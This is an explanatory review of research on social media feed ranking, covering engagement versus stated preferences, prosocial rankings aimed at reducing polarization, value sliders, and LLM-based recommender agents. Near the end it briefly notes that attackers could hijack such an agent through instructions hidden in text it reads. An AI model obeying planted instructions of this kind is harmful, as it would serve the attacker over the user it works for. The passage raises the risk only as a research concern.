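Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on the answers. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top 10, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking, and more happiness. Some of this is to be expected, since people rarely ask for more tweets like the ones that just annoyed them.

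As a side effect, the feed removed tweets from the other political side, which accounted for almost all the reduction in partisanship. Hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A reader could therefore have a calmer feed but still learn about opponents mainly from people who disliked them.

In another version, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. However, it added the researchers' judgement about hostility to what users had asked for. The pool of tweets was small, and about half of it came from the engagement ranking, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national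 survey. The study recorded immediate reactions, and only longer experiments can show whether a ranking changes people's political attitudes.

### Why behaviour and wishes diverge

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) starts from the psychological distinction between fast, automatic responses and slow, deliberate judgement. Fast responses are more frequent and vary less between people, so they are easier to predict. A system that learns to predict behaviour will therefore learn most about people's reflexes, even if nobody designed it to exploit them.

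Feedback then strengthens the bias, because the system's choices affect what people do next and the system learns from that behaviour. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but the hit songs varied between groups with identical starting conditions, and quality predicted popularity poorly. Download counts therefore partly reflect what the ranking showed people. Lerman argues that across millions of users, these effects add up to social problems such as polarization. The paper combines other researchers' findings into a theory, and it doesn't test how much each mechanism contributes.

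In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) compared what a small group of Americans aged 19 to 24 engaged with and what they said they wanted to see. Each person had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then divided 10 coins among eight different posts of the same types, according to how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more.

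The method probably enlarged the gap. Participants reacted under time pressure and could react to as many posts as they liked, but they had to divide a limited number of coins among the posts. The researchers also excluded four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to learn how people understand the gap, so the final sample of 20 can't show how common it is.

The interviews are more informative. One participant had liked a conspiracy theory post as a passing reaction, but the platform treated the like as a request and showed them many similar posts. Participants also arranged a feed for one of three fictional young people, and their choices overlapped with a ranking by engagement less than random orderings did. They weighed values against each other as they went. For example, one hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to increase hostility between the parties. Unlike the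 feed that Milli and colleagues simulated, these feeds mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement ranking did, though the researchers had deliberately supplied a balanced set of posts.

Some kinds of behaviour reflect people's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values in autumn 2024 and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. They then compared the two orderings of values using a correlation from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The values in posts from accounts that people followed correlated moderately with their own, at 0.30, while the values that X's ranking amplified correlated at −0.15.

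Reposts matched people's values best, at 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans, and likes matched them fairly well. Replies scored only −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, probably because people often reply to object. X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, so the ranking may have shown people more of what they objected to. Epstein and colleagues didn't test this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual behaviour included only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

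### Stated preferences are a proxy too

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Survey answers can predict behaviour poorly, and people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone may ask for more foreign news because they like to think of themselves as a person who reads it. If they skip it every evening, that may be better evidence of what they value than their answer. Skipping it may also reflect a judgement they would never think to report, such as that the articles are repetitive.

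Kim and colleagues tried to limit self-flattery by having participants build a feed for someone else, but this changed the question from what participants want to what a stranger ought to see. One participant left out a dark story because the fictional reader didn't "need to deal with something like this". People might resent a platform making that choice for them.

Some evidence also suggests that engagement captures something people want. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that experiments consistently find users more likely to keep using a platform in the long run if its feed is ranked by engagement rather than chronologically. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 internal presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", in which a Facebook employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal",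 since people preferred ranked feeds and used Facebook less without them.

The same employee thought ranking had a drawback that neither clicks nor survey answers would easily reveal. Because a ranked feed hides posts from friends who don't interest you, adding a friend has little downside. The employee thought friending someone had once been a sign of caring about them, and now meant only that they might one day post something interesting. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the employee was right, ranking had changed the kind of relationship Facebook meant it to serve, and people's later preferences would already reflect that change.

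Continued use can't resolve the dispute because it is also behaviour, and people return to things out of habit as well as because they value them. Careful reflection doesn't guarantee a better result either. Participants in the Twitter audit had time to consider each tweet, yet ranking by their answers still cut tweets from the other political side. Surveys also usually ask about one post at a time, so they miss what people want from the feed as a whole, such as balance. Like clicks, yes-or-no answers don't explain why someone chose a post.

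### How platforms rank now

Most large platforms, including X, still rely mainly on predicted behaviour. Meta says that Facebook's feed uses thousands of signals, many of them likes, shares and comments, to predict what each person will find most interesting. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) links the later decline in news visibility to such changes, using pages like Walmart's and the National Football League's for comparison.

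Surveys now affect some rankings directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Facebook asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers reduce each answer to one of two values and train a model to predict that value for people who were never asked. The model's inputs include the main system's existing predictions of behaviour, so it still relies on behaviour for much of its evidence.

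Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests were right about only 48.3 percent of the videos they picked as a match. The new model raised this to 63.2 percent. Its score is one input to the ranking, and a high score gives a video a modest boost. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Because measures of stated and revealed preferences improved together, the test doesn't show which Meta would sacrifice if they conflicted.

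Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, chose their survey question with retention in mind. *Retentive Relevance* asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Across 63,708 responses from 18 countries, the answers predicted next-day use better than answers about whether a video was worth people's time or matched their interests. Using the answers also improved retention and engagement in a 14-day experiment. But they are people's predictions of their own behaviour, and may reveal little about what those people value. Someone could truthfully answer "very likely" about videos they wish they could stop watching.

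The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes the use of surveys in recommendations as "far from pervasive", because good surveys take effort, answers are inconsistent and frequent questions annoy people. The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses surveys about inspiration and relevance to evaluate new models before launch, and the dating app Hinge asks users how their dates went. At many companies, however, employees' performance reviews depend on engagement, and most platforms don't run comparison tests for longer than three months. A feature that cuts annoying notifications may lower daily use at first and raise satisfaction only months later, when the product team may already have dropped it.

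## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: ranking by social effect

Clicks and survey answers both record how individual users respond to posts. A post can please everyone who sees it and still leave them more hostile to their neighbours, and neither measure would reflect that harm. Some researchers therefore want to score posts by their likely effect on society. They borrow their definitions from social scientists, who have long measured things like trust and political hostility.

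### From a survey scale to a ranking score

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) named the approach. A societal objective function is a ranking goal built from an established social-science measure. The paper's function is based on eight attitudes that political scientists study by survey, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties.

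The surveys describe people, so the researchers had to write new rules for judging posts. For dislike of opponents, they looked for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither got 1 point, one with either got 2, and one with both got 3. Each post got eight such ratings, which added up to a score between 8 and 24. The language model GPT-4 then applied the same rules, and its totals correlated at 0.75 with the human totals.

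In an experiment with 1,380 American party supporters, most participants read a feed of 60 political posts from Facebook. Those whose feeds put the high-scoring posts at the bottom were 0.25 standard deviations less hostile to the other party than those whose feeds were ranked by engagement. Ranking by GPT-4's scores produced the same difference in a second experiment. But this ranking had no significant effect on support for undemocratic practices, and a chronological feed reduced hostility about as much.

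Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved the test to people's own feeds on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that sent the text of their feeds to a language model. The model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. About a tenth of the posts people saw were flagged.

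After three days with the feed unchanged, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others. Control groups kept X's own order. Participants rated their feelings about the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). According to the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), people who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American public feeling. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals that run from almost zero to more than 4 degrees.

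The preprint found no significant change in how much people used X. In a commentary quoted by EurekAlert!, the researchers Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warned that findings from one platform may not hold for another, or for the same platform a few years later.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began with a contest for ranking algorithms, with $60,000 in prize money (Prosocial Ranking Challenge, *Frequently Asked Questions*). *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that followed, which tested five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, with a final sample of 9,386 people. Three of the rankings came from the contest. The organisers chose the other two, which used software from Google's Jigsaw unit and were partly funded by it.

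Several of the designs draw on bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people on both sides of a divide respond to well. Suppose 80 of 100 Democrats but only 10 of 100 Republicans would like post C, while 40 of each would like post D. A ranking by likes puts C first, with 90 likes to D's 80. A bridging ranking can score each post by its approval in the less enthusiastic group, which puts D first, with 40 likes to C's 10. Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) illustrates the idea with a similar case, in which the most divisive post comes last. Twitter used bridging to select notes that users had written about misleading tweets. Wojcik and colleagues' *Birdwatch* (2022) found that bridging was better than a non-bridging method at picking notes that people of differing politics considered helpful.

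The Challenge's simplest ranking, Uprank Bridging, reordered posts and comments by the average of six scores from Jigsaw's Perspective software: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The team dropped a seventh score, for nuance, after finding that it mostly identified long comments.

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same average and subtracted points for qualities such as insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage. Like X's formula, this is a weighted sum, so good qualities can make up for bad ones. For example, a post that loses 0.1 for an insult score of 0.8 regains it with a curiosity score of 0.6.

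Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of a person's feed. The language model GPT-4o searched for posts that contradict political stereotypes, and its instructions gave examples such as Texas producing more solar energy than California. Filters excluded posts that the model classified as frivolous, very pessimistic, strongly partisan or designed to provoke outrage. The ranking system also searched for posts that a user would probably disagree with but that came from a source the user usually agreed with.

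Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones meant to appeal to supporters of both parties. GPT-4o-mini estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. To qualify, a post needed an estimated score of at least 3 for both. The team didn't systematically check these estimates against the views of real Republicans and Democrats.

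Add News used reliability ratings of sources instead of scoring individual posts. It inserted stories from 95 highly rated news outlets, which made up at most 15 percent of what a person saw in a day. A quarter of the stories came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. Within that mix, it picked stories on topics similar to those already in the person's feed.

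### What changed

The researchers planned in advance to pool the five groups and compare them with people who kept the platforms' own rankings. Their main measure was an index of affective polarization, the difference between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other. The index combined the gap between two thermometer ratings with the gap in how comfortable people were having friends from each party.

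Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap, which averaged 40 points, narrowed by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues estimate that this gap has grown by 0.6 points a year over the long term, so the change would undo about two and a half years of that growth.

The table gives the results for each ranking compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

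| Ranking | Polarization index (standard deviations) | User experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
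| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

User experience got slightly worse overall, by 0.038 standard deviations. The index was based on asking people whether they had recently learned something useful on a platform, made a meaningful connection, had a bad experience or seen something they considered bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings accounted for most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post announcing the results, suggests two possible reasons: the team had little chance to test the rankings on users beforehand, and news about political opponents may be unpleasant to read.

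The experiment detected no effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Even Add News didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. But trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The paper reports that, for the pooled groups, daily time rose by 0.32 minutes on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. These changes are 12 to 22 seconds, but participants used X for only about three minutes a day on the computers in the study, so the rise there was around 11 percent. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can reduce polarization without necessarily losing engagement. That is a reasonable reading of the results for X, but four of the five rankings reduced time spent on Facebook.

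The pooled time figures need some caution because they are almost identical to the figures for the two Perspective rankings alone, and the simple average of all five estimates for X is only 0.13 minutes. The statistical model is probably the cause. It compares people at the same stage of the experiment on the same date, and the control group's nominal start date matched that of the Perspective rankings, which began about a month before the others. It is safer to rely on the separate estimates, which were positive on X for every ranking except Diverse Approval.

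### How strong the evidence is

The polarization result is fragile. The experiment had ten primary outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005, but the published estimate and its margin of error imply one of about 0.02. The 1.5-point thermometer change, on its own, is not significant even at the usual 5 percent level. In the result's favor, the researchers specified the index in advance, and all five rankings moved it in the same direction.

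Pooling the five rankings made a small effect easier to detect, but the rankings were quite different. A platform choosing one of them would want to know which works best, and the experiment was too small to show that they differed in their effect on polarization. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks the most promising, because it reduced polarization about as much as Add News did, but without a significant loss in user experience.

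Stray and colleagues describe their result as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. But the earlier figure measures warmth toward the other party, while the newer one measures the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, which also shrinks when they feel less warmly toward their own. The Challenge therefore probably had a smaller effect on feelings about the other party than the X study did.

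The researchers screened more than 250,000 people, of whom 17,095 installed the extension. The sample consists of the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January. Everyone had an unaltered feed for at least the first two weeks, so the new rankings can't have caused dropout in the first week. Later dropout was about equal across the groups, which makes the comparison between them fairer. Those who stayed may still not be typical of social media users, and 62 percent of the sample leaned Democratic.

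The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and participants had to do at least 30 percent of their social media use there. Their phones kept showing the usual feeds, which probably diluted the effect on attitudes. The time figures are also harder to interpret, because a person who spent less time on Facebook on a computer may have spent more on the phone.

A platform that adopted one of these rankings might see larger effects. Stray and colleagues expect people who become less hostile to share less hostile material, and politicians and journalists to adapt to what the ranking rewards. Facebook's experience with comments supports the idea that publishers adapt. It also suggests that once they know personal stories and compassion raise a post's rank, some will add them to posts that have no other merit. Nobody has a reason to try this in an experiment on scattered volunteers, so such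 an experiment can't show how well the scores would work if publishers did.

### What the rankings represent

Affective polarization is itself a proxy. Stray and colleagues want to reduce it because they think hostility between parties weakens trust, makes compromise harder and can lead to violence. They acknowledge in a footnote that other scholars find limited evidence that this hostility makes people support undemocratic norms or political violence. Their experiment reduced polarization without any detectable change in support for violence, and Jia and colleagues had earlier reduced hostility without changing support for undemocratic practices. Neither result refutes the link, since a tiny drop in hostility would probably have an even smaller effect on anything it influences. But a platform couldn't treat a drop in polarization as proof that democracy was healthier.

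The index also scores very different changes the same way. Suppose a voter rates her own party at 80 and the other at 20, a gap of 60. The gap falls to 40 if she warms to the other party and rates it 40, but also if she loses faith in her own party and rates it 60, while still rating the other at 20. In the experiment, people's estimated cooling toward their own side was about as large as their warming toward the other, though neither was significant separately. That cooling might reflect a mix of healthy scepticism and disgust with politics altogether.

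The scores for individual posts leave out more of the moral reasoning. Perspective's measure of moral outrage detects anger at people who seem to have violated the writer's values, but doesn't assess whether they did anything wrong. For example, a resident might write furiously that the council hid a report on lead in the drinking water. If the accusation is true, the anger is justified and the town needs to hear about it. If an inquiry later clears the council, the main reason for the anger is gone, but the post's outrage score stays the same because its words haven't changed.

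Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger may be appropriate in the face of injustice, and they recommend balancing several values so that no single one dominates. For example, a ranking could add a score for public importance, which might move the post about the lead back up. The designers would still have to make a single decision, applied to every post, about how much importance outweighs how much outrage.

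These rankings still represent something that engagement leaves out. Perspective can often distinguish an insult from a thoughtful question, which a ranking by predicted replies cannot do. Designers who say they want less contempt between citizens have also made a claim that others can examine and dispute. That claim is harder to find in a formula that rewards replies, even though Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter suggests that engagement ranking affects political feelings too.

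### Who may steer citizens' attitudes

A more basic objection is that, even if the scores are accurate, a company that ranks posts to change citizens' feelings about political parties is exercising political power without having been elected. Those feelings influence how people vote, whom they trust and what they are willing to protest against. People also have little chance to resist an influence they can't see. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 percent of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X.

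The volunteers in the Challenge agreed to take part. The recruitment text said that researchers were studying the effects of social media, trying to improve the user experience and making small changes to what people saw. It didn't mention polarization, because knowing the purpose could have influenced the volunteers' answers. Ethics boards often accept this kind of omission in research that people can leave at any time, but it would be a poor model for permanently changing the feeds of millions of people who had never volunteered.

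Stray and colleagues accept that algorithms designed to shift attitudes raise serious ethical and political questions. They reply that they want to make destructive conflict constructive, not eliminate conflict or enforce consensus, and they draw on theories of democracy that treat disagreement as essential. A campaigner could argue as hard as before for higher taxes or tighter borders, as long as they didn't treat opponents as enemies.

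This answers the objection that the researchers want everyone to agree. It is less convincing as a description of what they measured, because neither the thermometer nor the question about friends measures how people argue. A town where opponents debate fiercely but respectfully could have the same score as one where they have stopped talking about politics. The filters in Challenging Stereotypes also excluded strongly partisan posts from both sides, however polite they were.

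A rule that applies equally to everyone can still affect groups unequally. Piccardi and colleagues' model flagged 34 percent of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29 percent of those in Democrats' feeds. The difference may accurately reflect what X was showing them, and the effect on attitudes didn't differ detectably between the parties. But a Republican politician whose posts lost readers would want to know who wrote the definitions, and might not be reassured to learn that university researchers did.

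Jia and colleagues reply that platforms already embed values in their feeds, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately. Piccardi and colleagues point out that X was already deciding what people see. If every ranking influences citizens, refusing to consider that influence doesn't remove it. *Another algorithm is possible*, by Stafford, is more hopeful, arguing that people made these systems and could make them differently.

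That is a good reply to anyone who treats engagement ranking as neutral, but it doesn't establish who should choose the replacement. If a town's speed limit is arbitrary, the town still needs a legitimate way to set a new one, and having a better idea doesn't entitle someone to change the signs. Intention also matters. Many people would object more to a company that deliberately changes their feelings about a political party than to one that does so as a side effect of selling advertisements, even if the second does more damage.

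A chronological feed would avoid judging the content of posts, and in Jia and colleagues' first experiment it reduced hostility about as well as their own ranking did. But a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found that switching people to chronological feeds had no detectable effect on polarization. A chronological feed also favors whoever posts most often.

These rankings may be easiest to defend when people choose them. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source system meant to let users of the social network Bluesky choose among prosocial feeds and create their own. Letting users choose would largely resolve the complaint about authority, if they understood what each feed was designed to do. It might also weaken the social effect, since the people most hostile to the other party may be the least likely to pick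 a feed designed to reduce that hostility.

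## Feeds ranked by the values users state

People who choose among ready-made feeds still depend on values that somebody else built into those feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users of X set the values themselves, using a slider for each of 19 values, and reorders their feed to match.

### From a theory of values to a score

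The 19 values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who looked for values that people in every society would recognise. He defines a value as a goal that guides someone across many situations, so a person who values tolerance does so both at work and at home. His theory arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as caring for friends and concern for all people, share a motivation, and opposite values, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. The researchers chose this theory because any ranking favours some values at the expense of others, and the circle shows which ones are likely to compete.

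The language model GPT-4o scores each post, including its images and links, from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. Its instructions define the values and include two posts that the researchers scored by hand. A post that contradicts a value gets 0, as does a post unrelated to it, so a weather forecast and a joke mocking a religious festival both score 0 for tradition.

Users set each slider between −1 and 1. The system ranks posts by the same kind of weighted sum that platforms already use, but it uses scores for values instead of predicted reactions, and the user's weights instead of the company's. For example, a user might set caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and pleasure to −0.5, and leave the rest at zero.

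| Post | Caring | Achievement | Pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour organises meals for a sick family | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5.5 |
| A colleague finishes a marathon for a hospice | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A bar advertises its new cocktails | 0 | 0 | 6 | −3 |

The marathon comes first, although it expresses half as much caring as the meals, because achievement adds enough to its total. If the user lowers the weight on achievement to 0.25, the marathon's total falls to 4.5 and the meals come first. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum can't express a wish that depends on a combination, such as wanting to see caring only in posts about politics.

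### Whether people recognised the result

The first experiment tested one value at a time. In March 2025, 141 American users of X filled in a 57-item questionnaire about what mattered to them. In each of four rounds, they saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts, drawn from about 270 that X had picked for them. One feed kept X's order and the other put posts expressing one of their top values first. Participants then said which feed contained more of that value.

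Participants were right 76.1 percent of the time, and 52 of them got all four rounds right, compared with about nine expected from guessing. Among the values tested on at least 30 people, caring was the easiest to recognise, at 89.7 percent, and freedom of action was the hardest, at 62 percent. Participants did no better than chance on one value, avoiding upsetting other people.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to pick out the feed that followed their settings. Those who had moved one slider picked correctly 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for those who had moved more than one. People who had moved many sliders did not do significantly worse than those who had moved a few.

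Recognizing a feed ranked by stated values is a modest test, because the 20 most caring posts out of 270 ought to look different from an ordinary feed. Someone can also spot such a feed without wanting to read it. Each person used the system only once, so the experiments can't show whether people would keep choosing it over X's own ranking.

The 47 people who could move all 19 sliders mostly chose in line with their questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. They also showed a weak tendency not to raise values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle together. They raised openness to change and concern for others much more than security, tradition or personal success. X's own ranking had given the most prominence to pleasure and novelty.

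The new order of posts had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But a randomly shuffled feed would also have a correlation near zero, so the change in content is better evidence for that conclusion.

### More values, or none in particular

Nineteen values may be too few. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) collected 145 from six published lists, some by psychologists and some about social media. They kept only values that a model could identify in a single post. This ruled out "Control over your recommender", which concerns the platform, and "Diversity of Content", which describes a whole feed. They then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts, which left 78. Users of this library therefore have no slider for diversity, which matters because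 the audit of Twitter found that ranking posts by individual wishes can remove the other political side from view.

In an experiment with 257 people, some could use the whole library of values and others only one of the six lists. Those with the whole library adjusted about half of its values on average. They most often asked for more knowledge, usefulness and wisdom, and for less spam, collectivism and adherence to norms. In interviews with 12 other people, 10 preferred the library to a single list.

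The average weight on equality was 0.50 among people who had only the list it came from, but 0.07 among people with the full library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that more precise values, such as tolerance, took its place. That may be part of the explanation, but 14 of the 16 values that people adjusted most consistently also had weaker weights in the full library. The weight someone gives equality therefore seems to depend partly on which other values are available.

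A different approach is to let people type what they want. The system described by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, adds a term to the usual ranking formula:

score = usual score + (control weight × fit with the request)

Estimating the fit directly takes a lot of computation, because a platform with a million videos would have to run a language model a million times for every request. CTRL-Rec does most of this computation in advance. The researchers used a language model to produce 220,000 scores for how well films suited invented requests. They then trained two models on these scores to turn text into lists of numbers, one for requests and one for films. Multiplying the corresponding numbers in two lists and adding the products gives roughly the score that the language model would have produced.

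The system calculates the films' lists once and stores them. For each request, it calculates only one new list and then does some simple arithmetic. This takes little enough computation that the system can search a whole catalogue, whereas the slider system can only reorder posts that X has already selected. If X has supplied no posts about achievement, moving the achievement slider has no effect.

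Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd tried CTRL-Rec with genre and decade filters, and also tried the filters alone. On a 7-point scale, they rated the ease of expressing their preferences at 6.2 with CTRL-Rec and 3.2 without it, and their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 and 4.9. They liked about the same share of the suggested films either way. These were film enthusiasts comparing the system with two crude filters, so social media users might be harder to please. A platform would also normally set the control weight, which determines how much a user's request counts.

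To type a request, people have to know what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and what makes a post good. The others wrote a second description using written guidance. A model selected and ranked Bluesky posts to fit each description. One participant asked for game updates and scores, and the first feed was mostly soccer. The participant then answered a question about which leagues mattered, and liked the second feed much better.

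Of the people who did the interview, 48 percent preferred the feed it produced, 29 percent preferred the feed from their first description and 23 percent had no preference. Written guidance helped little, with 33 percent preferring the feed made after the guidance and 28 percent preferring the first. The interview improved on people's own descriptions, but the study didn't compare either feed with an engagement ranking. Some people found the interview feed repetitive because its instructions were so specific.

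People who were interviewed also rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that thinking about what they wanted had made these participants more exacting. If so, the interview partly created the preferences it recorded.

### Whose reading of a post counts

All systems that score posts for values assume a model can tell which values a post expresses. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X for Schwartz's 19 values. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed concern for all people and had nothing to do with tradition. But they disagreed about humility, which some saw in the reminder not to judge strangers too quickly.

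Across all the posts, the average correlation between two people's ratings was only 0.20, even though they had completed training and passed a short test. This figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because it leaves out cases in which neither person saw any values. For 8 of the 19 values, though, how strongly people held a value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post, so the disagreement wasn't just carelessness.

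Ordinary GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.165 with those of individual raters, lower than the correlation between raters. Training it on 600 posts that people largely agreed about raised the correlation to 0.294. Epstein and colleagues then asked each person 25 questions about disputed posts and used the answers to adjust the model's scores for that person, which raised it to 0.334.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reported a better result for ordinary GPT-4o, using posts from the same collection. On the scale from 0 to 6, its scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a typical person. Both results can be true because an average can hide disagreement among raters. If half the raters give the post about disability a 6 for humility and half give it a 0, a model that answers 3 matches the average exactly but agrees with none of them. A model more capable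 than GPT-4o might estimate the average better, but no single set of scores can match every rater when raters disagree.

Disagreement about which values a post expresses matters less for a whole feed than for a single post. Caring and humility were among the most disputed values, yet people recognised feeds ranked by them nearly 90 percent of the time. A reader can disagree with the model's labels on several posts out of 20 and still see which feed expresses more caring. The disagreement matters more to an author whose post is ranked lower because the model labelled it with a value that many readers wouldn't see in it.

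Personalised scores reduce the mismatch but also build in each reader's blind spots. Someone who sees caring only in posts from their own political side, and asks for more caring posts, would get more posts from that side.

### Acting on the desires one endorses

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown gives a deeper reason for giving people controls, based on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. First-order desires are for the things people want, while second-order desires concern which wants they would like to have or act on. An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but also wants to be free of that want. On this view, living authentically partly means acting on the desires one endorses on reflection.

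Brown argues that behaviour can't show which desires people endorse, so a recommender meant to support authenticity can hardly avoid asking them what they want. He also cites an experiment in which economists offered people hard-to-override limits on their screen time. With no reward, 78 percent set and kept limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day.

The slider experiments only partly support Brown's argument. People's settings reflected what they valued in life only loosely. That may be reasonable, since a nurse who looks after people all day may want jokes in the evening and fully endorse that wish. But setting a slider is also just another choice, made in a few minutes, and it may express a mood or a flattering self-image. None of the 19 values corresponds to the wish to use the phone less, which the screen-time experiment revealed, so a user whose feed matches their chosen values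 may still regret the hours spent on it.

Brown thinks authenticity also requires self-understanding, which too much control could hinder. He discusses the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. If she had specified everything she wanted to watch, she might never have asked herself whether she was bisexual. Brown proposes that systems tell people whom they seem to resemble and ask if they want more of what those people like. This still uses behaviour to suggest possibilities, so it supports combining behavioural data with users' requests, as CTRL-Rec does, rather than abandoning that data.

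### Replacing the platform's ranking

In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used…*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) propose a more complete break. Each person would have an agent, a language model that can use other software, to search social networks and the wider web for them. The agent would keep a written account of the person's preferences and of relevant social values, which the person could read and correct. It would also keep track of what it had already shown them, so it could aim for balance across the whole feed.

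Large platforms currently have an advantage because their rankings improve as they record more people's behaviour. An agent that understood posts and requests directly wouldn't need those records, so a small company or a research group could run one. Popowski and colleagues built feeds that used no engagement signals, which shows that this is possible in principle.

It is less clear whether such feeds would be good enough. Carroll and colleagues point out that people mention only a small part of what they want. Behaviour helps a recommender guess the rest. Alexandria and the slider system both started from posts that X's engagement ranking had already chosen. Some participants complained that the Bluesky feeds contained irrelevant posts, though this was partly because the feeds drew on only 20,000 posts.

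Lazar and colleagues concede that attackers could hijack an agent with instructions hidden in the text it reads, and that technology companies could use agents to control people's lives in finer detail than platforms do now. They also see no easy way to spare people the effort of directing an agent. They still argue for building such systems and trying them out, which they call the only decisive test.

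### What a personal setting leaves out

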